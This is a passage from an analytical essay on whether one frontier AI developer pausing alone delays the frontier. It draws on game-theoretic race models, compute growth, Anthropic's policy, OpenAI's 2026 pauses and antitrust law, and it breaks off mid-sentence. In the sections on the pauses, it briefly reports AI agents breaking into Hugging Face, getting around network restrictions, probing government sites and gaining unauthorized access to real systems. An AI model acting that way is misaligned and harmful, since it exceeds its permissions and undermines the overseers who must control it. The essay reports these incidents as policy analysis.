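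A leader that is six months ahead could therefore pause for a year without losing its lead, and this would delay the frontier by a full year. The simpler formula gives a delay of 10.8 months for the same pause because it assumes that the follower runs at full speed until it catches up.

Gan inferred the 80 percent figure, which nobody has measured, from estimates by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals. The group estimated that the leading country was four to eight months ahead and that the follower would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A four-month lead would imply that borrowing supplied 94 percent of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead would imply 58 percent. If the follower could close a six-month gap in six months, the same calculation would put borrowing at zero. The percentages therefore show what the group's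 estimates imply about borrowing, but they are not independent evidence for those estimates.

The percentage also includes what the follower learns from the leader's old discoveries, which remain useful after a pause begins, so it is not quite a dependence share.

A leader that slows down instead of stopping can keep its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower can through its own research alone. In the example, that is a fifth of the leader's normal speed. In Gan's full model, progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, and borrowing supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. The leader in that model could cut capability research from 50 percent of its compute to 0.85 percent and still finish first, but development would take 47 months instead of the 18 it takes at full speed.

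Gan's scenario follows two countries from the point when AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent when both race and 29 percent when the leader pauses for 12 months while continuing safety research. If the follower remains dangerous until it finishes too, the same pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent.

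### Compute that keeps growing

A developer that pauses training can still buy chips. When it restarts, it has more compute than it had when it stopped and can cover the same ground faster. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a developer's compute doubles every six months whether or not it pauses, and research speed rises with the square root of the compute in use:

research speed = productivity of the current model × √(research compute)

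After a one-year pause, the developer has four times as much compute. It could then follow its original path, a year late, with one-eighth of its compute instead of half. If it still used half, it would move through each level of capability twice as fast as it would have without the pause.

The delay therefore shrinks after the restart. The table applies the model's equations to pauses at the start of Gan's 18-month scenario:

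| Length of pause | Time from restart to finish | Finish | Delay at the finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Month 18 | |
| 6 months | 14.4 months | Month 20.4 | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | Month 39.6 | 21.6 months |

The first levels of capability after the restart are still delayed by the full length of the pause. A pause meant to give society time to prepare for the next model would delay that model by nearly the pause's full length, while one meant to put off the most powerful systems would delay them by much less.

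Growing compute also helps a paused developer catch up with a rival that never stopped. Under Gan's assumptions, if two identical developers start level and one pauses for six months, the paused developer is six months behind when it restarts but only about 2.7 months behind a year later. The rival's compute has grown just as much, but the paused developer can repeat the rival's earlier work with far more compute than the rival had at the time. It never fully catches up unless it also learns from the rival or devotes more compute to research.

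In Gan's model of two countries, the leader can lose the lead and win it back. If the leader pauses for three years and the follower does not, the follower overtakes it, but the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6. Once in front, the follower has nobody ahead of it to borrow knowledge from and must rely on its own research, which is only 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability and date.

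This result does not apply to developers that are nearly equal. A follower with as much compute as the leader, and no need to borrow, would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. It needs less than six months because it has more compute than the leader had when making the same progress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are much closer to this case than to one where the follower depends on borrowing for most of its progress.

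The assumption that compute grows during a pause is also doubtful for a company acting alone. A company that stops improving its models may lose customers and investors, and would struggle to double its compute every six months. If it rented its idle chips to a rival, the added compute would help the rival. Gan acknowledges that slowing down can change how much developers invest, but Gan's model keeps the growth rate of compute fixed.

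In a coordinated pause, growing compute makes cheating easier. In Gan's model, a follower that secretly restarted on the first day would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it restarted after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though neither side's models had improved during the pause. Inspectors would therefore have to detect violations faster the longer the pause lasted. In Gan's example, an agreement would be worth its monitoring costs to the two countries for almost 19 months. That period would be almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, and no agreement would be possible if it cost twice as much. These limits depend on values that Gan chose for illustration.

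### Rivals that choose their own speed

So far, the rival has carried on as fast as it can. Rivals may also change their plans when a developer slows down. Models of this kind go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how careful to be. The team with the highest score wins:

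score = skill − safety precautions

The winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. In one version of the model, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, skill counts for as much as precautions, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three and 80 percent with five. Each team makes a single choice, so the nearest thing to unilateral restraint is for one team to drop out. If one of three teams drops out, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 50 percent. It falls much less if one of five does.

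In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three developers that start level with equal compute. Each devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety research, chooses a fixed share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe caused by any of them wipes out the future profits of all three. They also compete for a prize, the commercial leadership of the industry, and finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning it:

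chance of winning = e^(−0.075 × own finishing month) ÷ the sum of e^(−0.075 × finishing month) over all developers

Three developers that finish together each have a one-in-three chance. If one finishes a year before the other two, its chance is 55 percent.

A developer in this contest must decide whether to delay one more month. The extra month allows more safety research, which lowers the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance.

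If a common rule slows all three developers equally, none of them falls behind the others. The only cost of another month of delay is that profits arrive a month later, which Gan values at 0.25 percent. The developers as a group therefore benefit from any further month that lowers H by at least 0.0025.

A developer that slows down alone pays the same 0.25 percent, and its worse chance of winning costs it about another 2.5 percent. It also gets only a third of the safety benefit that a delay by all three would bring, because the other two remain as dangerous as before. It accepts another month only if a delay by everyone would lower H by three times its own cost:

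3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) ≈ 8.3%, or 0.083

This requirement is 33 times as strict as the one under a common rule. Developers that would all benefit from slowing down together therefore choose to race. A voluntary pledge to slow down would not last either, because each developer would gain by breaking it.

### When one of three developers almost stops

Gan then has one developer reduce its capability research regardless of what the others do, and calculates how they respond. In the most extreme case, it cuts research to 0.06 percent of its compute, the share that a common rule would set for everyone. The finishing dates for the three cases of unilateral restraint below come from applying Gan's formula to the rivals' research shares:

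| | Rivals' research share | First developer finishes | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | Month 18 | 75% |
| One cuts research to 10% | 46% | About month 18.5 | 68% |
| One cuts research to 5% | 44% | About month 19 | 65% |
| One cuts research to 0.06% | 35% | About month 20 | 57% |
| All three cut research to 0.06% | 0.06% | Month 69 | 6% |

One developer's near-total stop thus reduces risk only about a quarter as much as the common rule does. It delays the frontier by about two months, compared with 51 months under the common rule.

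Most of that reduction in risk comes from almost eliminating one source of danger, not from the rivals' response. Gan assumes that each of the three developers causes a third of the total hazard, so the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61 percent if the other two had stayed at 50 percent. If the danger came mainly from whichever model was most capable, stopping one of three equal developers would reduce the risk much less.

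The rivals slow down because they have more to lose in a catastrophe. With one developer practically out of the contest, each of the other two has about an even chance of winning the prize instead of one in three. But they also have a reason to speed up, because a small head start changes the odds most when they are close to even.

Which effect is stronger depends on how large the prize for leading is relative to what each developer would be worth without it. If one of three developers slows down slightly, the others slow down if the prize is more than three times that value and speed up if it is less. Gan set the prize at exactly three times that value, so a very small slowdown has no effect on the rivals. For a near-total stop, Gan's formula puts the turning point much lower, at a prize about equal to that value, and the rivals would speed up only if the prize were smaller.

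Gan emphasizes that the numbers are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the importance of a head start so that the model would produce a 50 percent research share, which was not derived from evidence about real companies. Halving that importance lowers the share to 8 percent, and doubling it raises the share to 95 percent, the highest the model allows. Because the results are so sensitive to this choice, the fall from 50 to 35 percent is not a forecast of how OpenAI or Google would react to a pause at Anthropic.

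Coordination helps less when the risk from racing is lower. If racing carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule would reduce it to about 4 percent. If racing carried less than about a 12 percent chance, the model could not explain a research share as low as 50 percent, because developers would have too little reason to hold back. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though those estimates do not assume development at full speed.

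In the model, safety rules reduce risk much less if they don't also limit developers' speed. If all three developers had to devote 25 percent of their compute to safety research, they would respond by putting the other 75 percent into capability research, leaving none for serving customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed.

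### Stopping to let a rival catch up

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps it, so none can slow down to see whether the others follow. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a full stop) to 1. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed v between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only when the more capable firm is above the level that safety knowledge can handle, and the danger grows with the distance above it. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

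A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves, which means moving forward only as fast as safety knowledge. Either pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm would gain by departing from it alone. Which patterns are equilibria depends on the danger of racing, expressed as a constant hazard that would make racing equally attractive:

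| Hazard from racing | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − v) × (α − β) | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| Between the two thresholds | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − v) × α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

The lower threshold is the extra profit growth both firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. The upper threshold is the extra growth a firm gets by racing when its rival will race regardless. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and v is 0.5, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, which falls between them, so both firms would be better off if they both slowed down, but neither wants to slow down if the other never will.

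In the same example, one firm starts slightly ahead, exactly at the level that safety knowledge can handle. It may choose to slow down and let its rival draw level, giving up its advantage in return for lasting safety. The rival has an incentive to catch up because only the more capable firm's position creates danger, so it can increase its profit without increasing risk. Once the two are level, both can move forward at the pace of safety knowledge, and each knows that the other would respond if it pulled ahead.

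If the rival keeps racing after it catches up, a leader that waits loses its lead and gains only a short period of safety. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that the leader would earn 0.3396 by waiting and 0.3448 by racing immediately, measured against its initial profits. That 1.5 percent difference is enough to make the leader race. Two leaders with the same technology and facing the same danger could therefore make opposite choices if they expect their rivals to act differently.

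Above the upper threshold, the leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the time without danger is worth more to it than the part of its lead it loses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries, also derives conditions under which the front-runner would pause while the other kept racing.

Faster safety progress makes restraint easier, because pacing then means giving up less growth. If v rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A leader far above the safe level may still prefer to race forever, since safety knowledge would take too long to catch up and the leader's existing models would remain dangerous in the meantime.

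### What rivals can see

Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their best models. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm develops a capability and when it releases the capability and its rival finds out. During the delay, a firm can race while appearing to go slowly. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the cheating firm has a lead that the rival cannot close, equal to the delay times (1 − v).

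At intermediate levels of hazard, firms can hold back only if the delay is short enough, and the longest delay that allows this rises steeply with the hazard. With the example's values for profits and safety and a constant hazard, that limit is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Firms will not hold back at low hazard, however short the delay is, but they can do so with any delay if the hazard is high enough.

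Developers sometimes delay releasing a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by having outside evaluators work inside the company. A developer that secretly withheld a finished, powerful model could make its rivals less willing to slow down.

Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In the two-team case described earlier, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the teams know each other's skill. This happens because each team acts only once. A team that knows a rival is close behind takes more risks to stay ahead, and it cannot respond to restraint with restraint. When firms can watch each other and adjust, information also lets them reward a rival for slowing down. AI developers make many decisions over several years,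 so their situation is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Whether a firm can restart also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can never resume, and the danger comes only from pushing the frontier further. Each firm would like to stop second, because it would then be permanently ahead. The race still ends if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. They eventually reach a level at which continuing alone is no longer worth the risk, so a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too.

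That reasoning fails if news of a stop travels slowly. A firm that stopped would see its rival continue for some time, so both may prefer never to stop, which makes disaster certain. The same thing happens if each firm thinks it too likely that the other is the kind that never stops. Faster detection can even make matters worse at first, because each firm loses less by waiting to see the other stop first. A reversible pause avoids part of this problem, since the developer can restart if nobody follows.

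### Competition with and without shared knowledge

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, and Gan's race between three developers, each developer has its own frontier and no knowledge passes between developers. When one developer stops, the others can do as much research with their compute as before, and they slow down only if they choose to.

Spillovers would add to the delay. In Gan's race, the two remaining developers cut research to 35 percent of their compute and finished in about month 20. If losing the third developer's discoveries also cut their speed by 30 percent, they would finish between months 24 and 25. One developer's near-total stop would then delay the frontier by more than six months instead of two. This calculation assumes that the two developers would keep research at 35 percent of their compute, although they might change that share if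 research became less productive.

Gan includes spillovers between developers only in the extreme case of full and immediate publication, which puts all developers on one shared frontier. They then slow down to the same pace as under a common rule, with research falling from 50 percent of compute to an average of 0.06 percent. Developers can't get ahead of each other, so faster research no longer improves their chances of winning the prize. Each developer's research also advances all the others, so each developer takes into account all of the danger its research creates instead of a third of it.

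Unilateral restraint has no effect in this case, because the developers care only about the speed of the shared frontier, not about who does the research. If one of the three stopped, the other two could each raise their share from 0.06 to 0.09 percent, and the frontier would advance as fast as before. For developers this dependent on one another, a simple count of borrowed ideas would suggest a large slowdown, because it does not account for the other two increasing their own research to make up for the loss.

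If developers publish their research late or only in part, some of the competition between them returns. A developer that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, and one that keeps some of its research secret has a private reason to speed up again. Gan's model of two countries includes partial borrowing, but its follower races at full speed whatever the leader does. None of these models combines partial spillovers with rivals that choose how to respond.

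Partial spillovers could change those choices in either direction. If rivals copy each new method within a few months, a lead is worth less and developers have less reason to race for it. A developer that pauses also gives up less, because it can learn from the others while it waits. But a rival that has relied on the paused developer's discoveries may decide to do more research of its own, and could need those discoveries less by the time the paused developer restarts.

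## Whether a unilateral pause slows progress or only changes who leads

The usual argument against a pause by one AI developer has four premises:

1. Rivals need little from the developer that stops.
2. Its staff, customers and computing power move to them.
3. They do not follow its example.
4. The new leader is less careful.

If rivals need little from the developer that pauses and they carry on, the pause delays the frontier by roughly the length of that developer's lead, however long the pause lasts. A pause by one of several evenly matched companies would therefore be nearly useless, but it would do no harm unless the company that takes the lead is less careful or rivals gain enough staff and customers to speed up.

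### Anthropic's essay and its policy

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic granted that one company could pause immediately, but expected this to accomplish much less than a pause by several, mainly because a lone pause "would not create the wider deliberative process that is currently missing". Anthropic did not estimate how long a lone pause would delay the frontier. It thought more time would probably be good for the world, but a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Anthropic expected to pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

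Anthropic had already changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, on similar grounds. The company used to describe the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors did. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. It later widened the exception to cover cases where a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards.

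Anthropic dropped the pledge on February 24, 2026, explaining in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) that a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that more capable models would need, such as security against the most skilled state hackers. It also argues in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer stopped to improve safety while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

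Appendix A of the policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence indicates that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
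| Strong evidence indicates that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research.

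Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead covers the case in which a unilateral pause works best. Under the simple formula for the delay to the frontier, each month of the pause adds a full month of delay until a rival catches up, which is about when the promise expires.

The appendix contains no commitment to delay when several developers are close in capability and one of them has weak safeguards. This may well be the most dangerous situation, and developers were close in late October 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic clarified in April that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

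Clear evidence that no competitor is close will also be hard to get, because companies keep finished models secret for months. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it misjudged how close OpenAI was.

### How much rivals would lose

The main reasons to think rivals need little from a developer that pauses are that the leading developers are close together and that much of their progress comes from compute. OpenAI, for example, must have had GPT-5.5 well under way before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Companies that buy more chips every year would keep improving for a while without new ideas from outside.

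The director of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause, argued in a personal capacity that a pause by the United States alone would slow development worldwide, because competitors would have no frontier research to follow and would take longer to reach the same insights themselves.

Other people who favor restraint argue that most of the field follows a few American developers. For example, they say OpenAI's o1 led many groups to put large resources into an approach those groups had only been trying out. On this view, if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped, powerful AI might arrive five to ten years later.

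That figure is a guess, and a pause by all three developers would have much more than three times the effect of a pause by one. Suppose each has a 50 percent chance of finding a given important idea within a year, independently of the others, and that nobody else would find it. The chance that at least one finds it is 87.5 percent. With one developer paused, the chance falls to 75 percent, so the field loses about a seventh of its new ideas. With two paused it loses three-sevenths, and with all three paused it loses all of them.

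A unilateral pause would matter more if only one developer were willing to bet on an approach, because nobody would replace it when it stopped. OpenAI may have been in that position with GPT-3, whose usefulness its rivals had not foreseen. By 2026 the leading companies were all pursuing similar methods on a huge scale, which makes any one of them easier to replace.

The o1 example is also weaker evidence than it looks, because DeepSeek had its reinforcement learning method before o1 came out. OpenAI's success probably brought the spending forward, but nobody knows by how much.

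The evidence therefore supports a weak form of the premise. Rivals at the frontier would lose some progress, though probably not most of it. Developers further behind could lose more, but they would not take the lead during a short pause anyway.

### Whether people, customers and compute would move

OpenAI and Anthropic had commercial reasons to fear a long pause in 2026 because they were preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described them as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers switched to a more capable model.

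A company that pauses training can still sell its existing models, so its customers have little reason to leave at first. They have more reason once a rival releases a clearly better model, so the company will probably lose more customers the longer the pause lasts.

Some who favor a unilateral pause note that Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use Claude for any lawful purpose seemed to help its business more than it hurt. Critics reply that customers may admire a company for refusing a contract and still leave if it stops improving its product. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows how customers would respond to a six-month pause.

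A pause could also help a company keep staff. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its August pause. Several people who had worked on safety and ethics at OpenAI had recently left. Researchers who leave the industry over safety concerns don't take their knowledge to a rival. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* describes Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and then left the industry in September, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives".

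Compute would move to rivals more slowly than people would. A developer that pauses keeps its chips and data center contracts, and can use them for safety research or to serve customers. Rivals would get the chips only if the company rented them out, sold them or ran short of money. A pause of a few weeks should shift hardly any resources to rivals, but a year-long pause might shift a lot.

### Whether others would follow

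Competitors have copied an Anthropic safety policy before. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since. The frameworks also served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so one company's example can also influence competitors through legislation.

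A company gives up far less by publishing a framework than by stopping a training run, though. Companies can also copy each other in weakening commitments. Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge as an excuse to weaken their own.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites the failure of the best-known call for a pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to stop their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the request, but no developer paused. Felstead attributes this to developers' lack of confidence that others would follow. Because no company paused first, however, the episode does not show how developers would respond to a competitor that had already stopped.

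One proposal for such a test is that Anthropic stop all work on more capable models for three months, move its staff to safety research, let outsiders verify this, and ask the other developers to join. Supporters say this would put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have said they would stop if others did. They also expect governments to take a warning more seriously from a company that is giving up money. For example, after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, the head of Germany's information security agency called for a national AI safety institute.

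Skeptics object that a company can make this move only once, and that it is very unlikely to lead to a global pause. A promise to stop "if others do" may also apply only if everyone else stops, in which case one company's pause would not trigger it.

Even a low chance could matter if it led to a long pause. Suppose three developers are level, the dependence share is 30 percent, and one of them pauses for three months. Its direct effect is a delay of 0.9 months. If there is also a 10 percent chance that its example leads to a joint pause of a year, the expected delay is:

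0.9 × 0.9 months + 0.1 × 12 months ≈ 2 months

More than half of the expected delay comes from the unlikely joint pause. So people who fully agree about knowledge spillovers could still disagree about a lone pause because they expect different political reactions. Williams and Freund thought a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted collective action, though they had never considered such a pause likely.

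Statements in favor of slowing AI development spread quickly in 2026. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition appeared in late July, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, according to Nolan. Its signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools to control the pace of AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not call for a pause, and they acknowledged that competitive pressure kept any company from slowing down alone, as Axios reported.

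On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress worldwide and for independent auditors to check the companies. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, quickly agreed in social media posts. Agreeing required no sacrifice from them, and Isaac notes that Musk's company SpaceX had been increasing its spending on AI.

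OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saw unilateral slowdowns as a step toward a joint one. OpenAI had already begun to slow down when he said he hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work at least three times between July and October 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives details of the summer pauses. A Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI pauses frontier model training again"), describes the scope of the September pause, and OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* gives its dates.

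| Pause | What prompted it | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Work resumed piece by piece under new controls |
| Announced August 18 | The July breach, and signs that an unreleased model, Astra, had critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
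| September 20 to October 1 | An agent got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use for the newest models | ChatGPT and the service for developers |

In September OpenAI also decided not to restart the training run in which the agent had escaped. On September 28 it delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to limit unauthorized behavior.

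Anthropic also slowed some of its work, although four days before OpenAI's August announcement it had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios reported that OpenAI had been the first to back down. On August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

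Anthropic explained that its own models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach on July 21 had prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it reported three incidents on July 30. OpenAI's disclosure of an accident therefore had a clearer effect on Anthropic than its decision to pause did.

By September 2, Anthropic was only the second leading developer to reveal a pause, according to Nolan. A popular AI commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, credited both companies' pauses to the petition. But OpenAI's first stop came before the petition appeared, and each company cited its own incidents. Two companies with similar models and similar accidents could easily slow down at the same time without either following the other.

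Other developers also can't follow an example until it is public. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains its models, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic described the freeze in its August 31 post, months after it had ended.

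**Did rivals gain?** Tech Brew (2026) described Anthropic as on the rise in August and OpenAI as under visible strain. But it traced Anthropic's momentum to earlier in the year, so the pause cannot explain most of that momentum. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that by September 2, OpenAI was about to release Astra broadly, with its strongest hacking abilities limited to trusted testers. The tie between the two companies in late October also does not suggest that OpenAI had lost its place.

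Any loss from the August pause might appear later. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its frontier research, and Altman expected the pause to affect later releases rather than the next ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Pauses this short can reveal very little about knowledge spillovers. The frontier rises by about half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index in two weeks, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. If a rival depended on OpenAI for 30 percent of its progress, a complete two-week stop would delay it by about four days. OpenAI's stops were partial, and rivals still had months of its earlier work to learn from. The lack of a visible slowdown at Anthropic or Google is therefore no evidence that they don't depend on OpenAI.

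The new safeguards may delay OpenAI more than the August pause did. The company estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covers. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, as in the earlier calculation, it needs about a month and a half of growth to make up for that increase. Monitoring would delay OpenAI by at most this long, because the company does not monitor all of its computing in this way.

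The pauses show that a leading company will interrupt valuable work after its own systems fail, and that it can restart and then stop again. OpenAI also acted on a danger that had not yet caused an incident. In August, it kept many Astra workloads on hold until they met stricter security rules, because the model might have critical hacking ability, although Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. But the pauses don't show that a company would stop for half a year.

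The pauses also gave rivals few clear terms to follow. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". A competitor could not tell from that statement what would end the pause or when. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive. In her view, pacing means companies take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, so it needs no fixed length.

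### Why companies cannot simply agree to pause

If one company's example is unlikely to move the others, they could instead agree to pause together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits to competition of an agreement between competitors against the harm, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Felstead argues that a court could see a joint pause as such an agreement, because competitors would be promising one another not to develop or release products.

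A company that pauses on its own makes no agreement, so the same law is of little concern. The risk rises with the strength of the commitment. Felstead illustrates this with a scheme by Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, under which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, which then pause work on similar models until they have made them safe. Felstead compares three versions:

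| Version | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| The companies sign a formal agreement to pause | High |

Verification, a duty to notify and penalties for cheating make a joint pause more credible, but they also make it easier to prove in court that an agreement existed. Anthropic's condition that others verifiably stop therefore favors the arrangements with the greatest legal risk.

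Companies could argue that a pause protects the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from a professional society of engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that it would lead to dangerous work, and the court held that the law does not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is unsafe. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general.

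Despite the antitrust risk, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier developers to immediately establish a mutually agreed framework for pacing, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September. Their letter does not protect developers from antitrust suits. Felstead suggests that federal agencies could explain how they would treat such agreements, or that Congress could require developers to stop at certain levels of capability. Developers that stopped because the law required it would not be conspiring.

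As long as the law is unclear, pausing separately is legally safer for companies than agreeing to pause together, but it is probably less effective. A company can stop by itself and say publicly why. Its competitors can then each decide to stop too, and American courts do not treat similar behavior alone as proof of an agreement. But no contract would keep any of them from restarting.

### Whether the new leader would be less careful

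Anthropic's argument that a pause could make the world less safe depends on who would take the lead. Felstead notes that every frontier developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors, which cannot be true of all of them, and conclude that it should keep going.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a pause days after Anthropic had said it did not need one, although many people considered OpenAI the less cautious company. This complicates the premise that a pause hands the lead to a less careful rival. If OpenAI had reasoned that way, it would have kept training. Both companies had serious incidents that summer, traced them partly to flaws in reinforcement learning, and built similar systems to monitor their models, so an outsider could not confidently tell from this record which was more careful.

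A single pause by Anthropic would give the lead to OpenAI or Google, not to the company with the fewest safeguards. This weakens the objection that pausing lets less careful developers set the pace. It is still a good objection to a rule that every careful developer must stop when it sees a serious risk, because only the less careful ones would remain.

A pause might also be worthwhile even if it lets a somewhat less careful developer take the lead. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if the current leader stays ahead and 12 percent if its closest rival takes over. The pause leaves the risk unchanged if the extra time lets researchers and governments reduce the rival's risk by a sixth, from 12 percent to 10. If the rival would create a 20 percent risk, they would have to cut it in half. Nobody has measured these numbers, so the comparison between the two developers depends on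 personal judgments about companies that reveal only part of what they do.

Another reason to stay in front, according to Anthropic's policy, is that a developer that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research. A paused company can still study its existing models, and OpenAI gave safety work priority when it moved research to more secure systems. But after a long pause, a company's findings might not apply to its rivals' newer models, and those rivals might pay less attention to its advice.

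### The dispute over the United States and China

The same argument about countries does not apply directly to companies. If Anthropic had paused in late October 2026, OpenAI would still have been just as far ahead of China, so the American lead would not have shrunk much. The fear of losing to China applies mainly to a pause by all American developers, or by one far ahead of the rest.

Critics of an American pause argue that it would use up a lead the country may need later. A country that is well ahead can slow down when its systems become most dangerous without losing its lead. If it has already let its rival catch up, both may feel they have no time for safety. These critics tend to support binding international agreements, and some also want governments to restrain their own companies, but they object to pausing first without an agreement.

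There are at least three ways this could turn out to be wrong:

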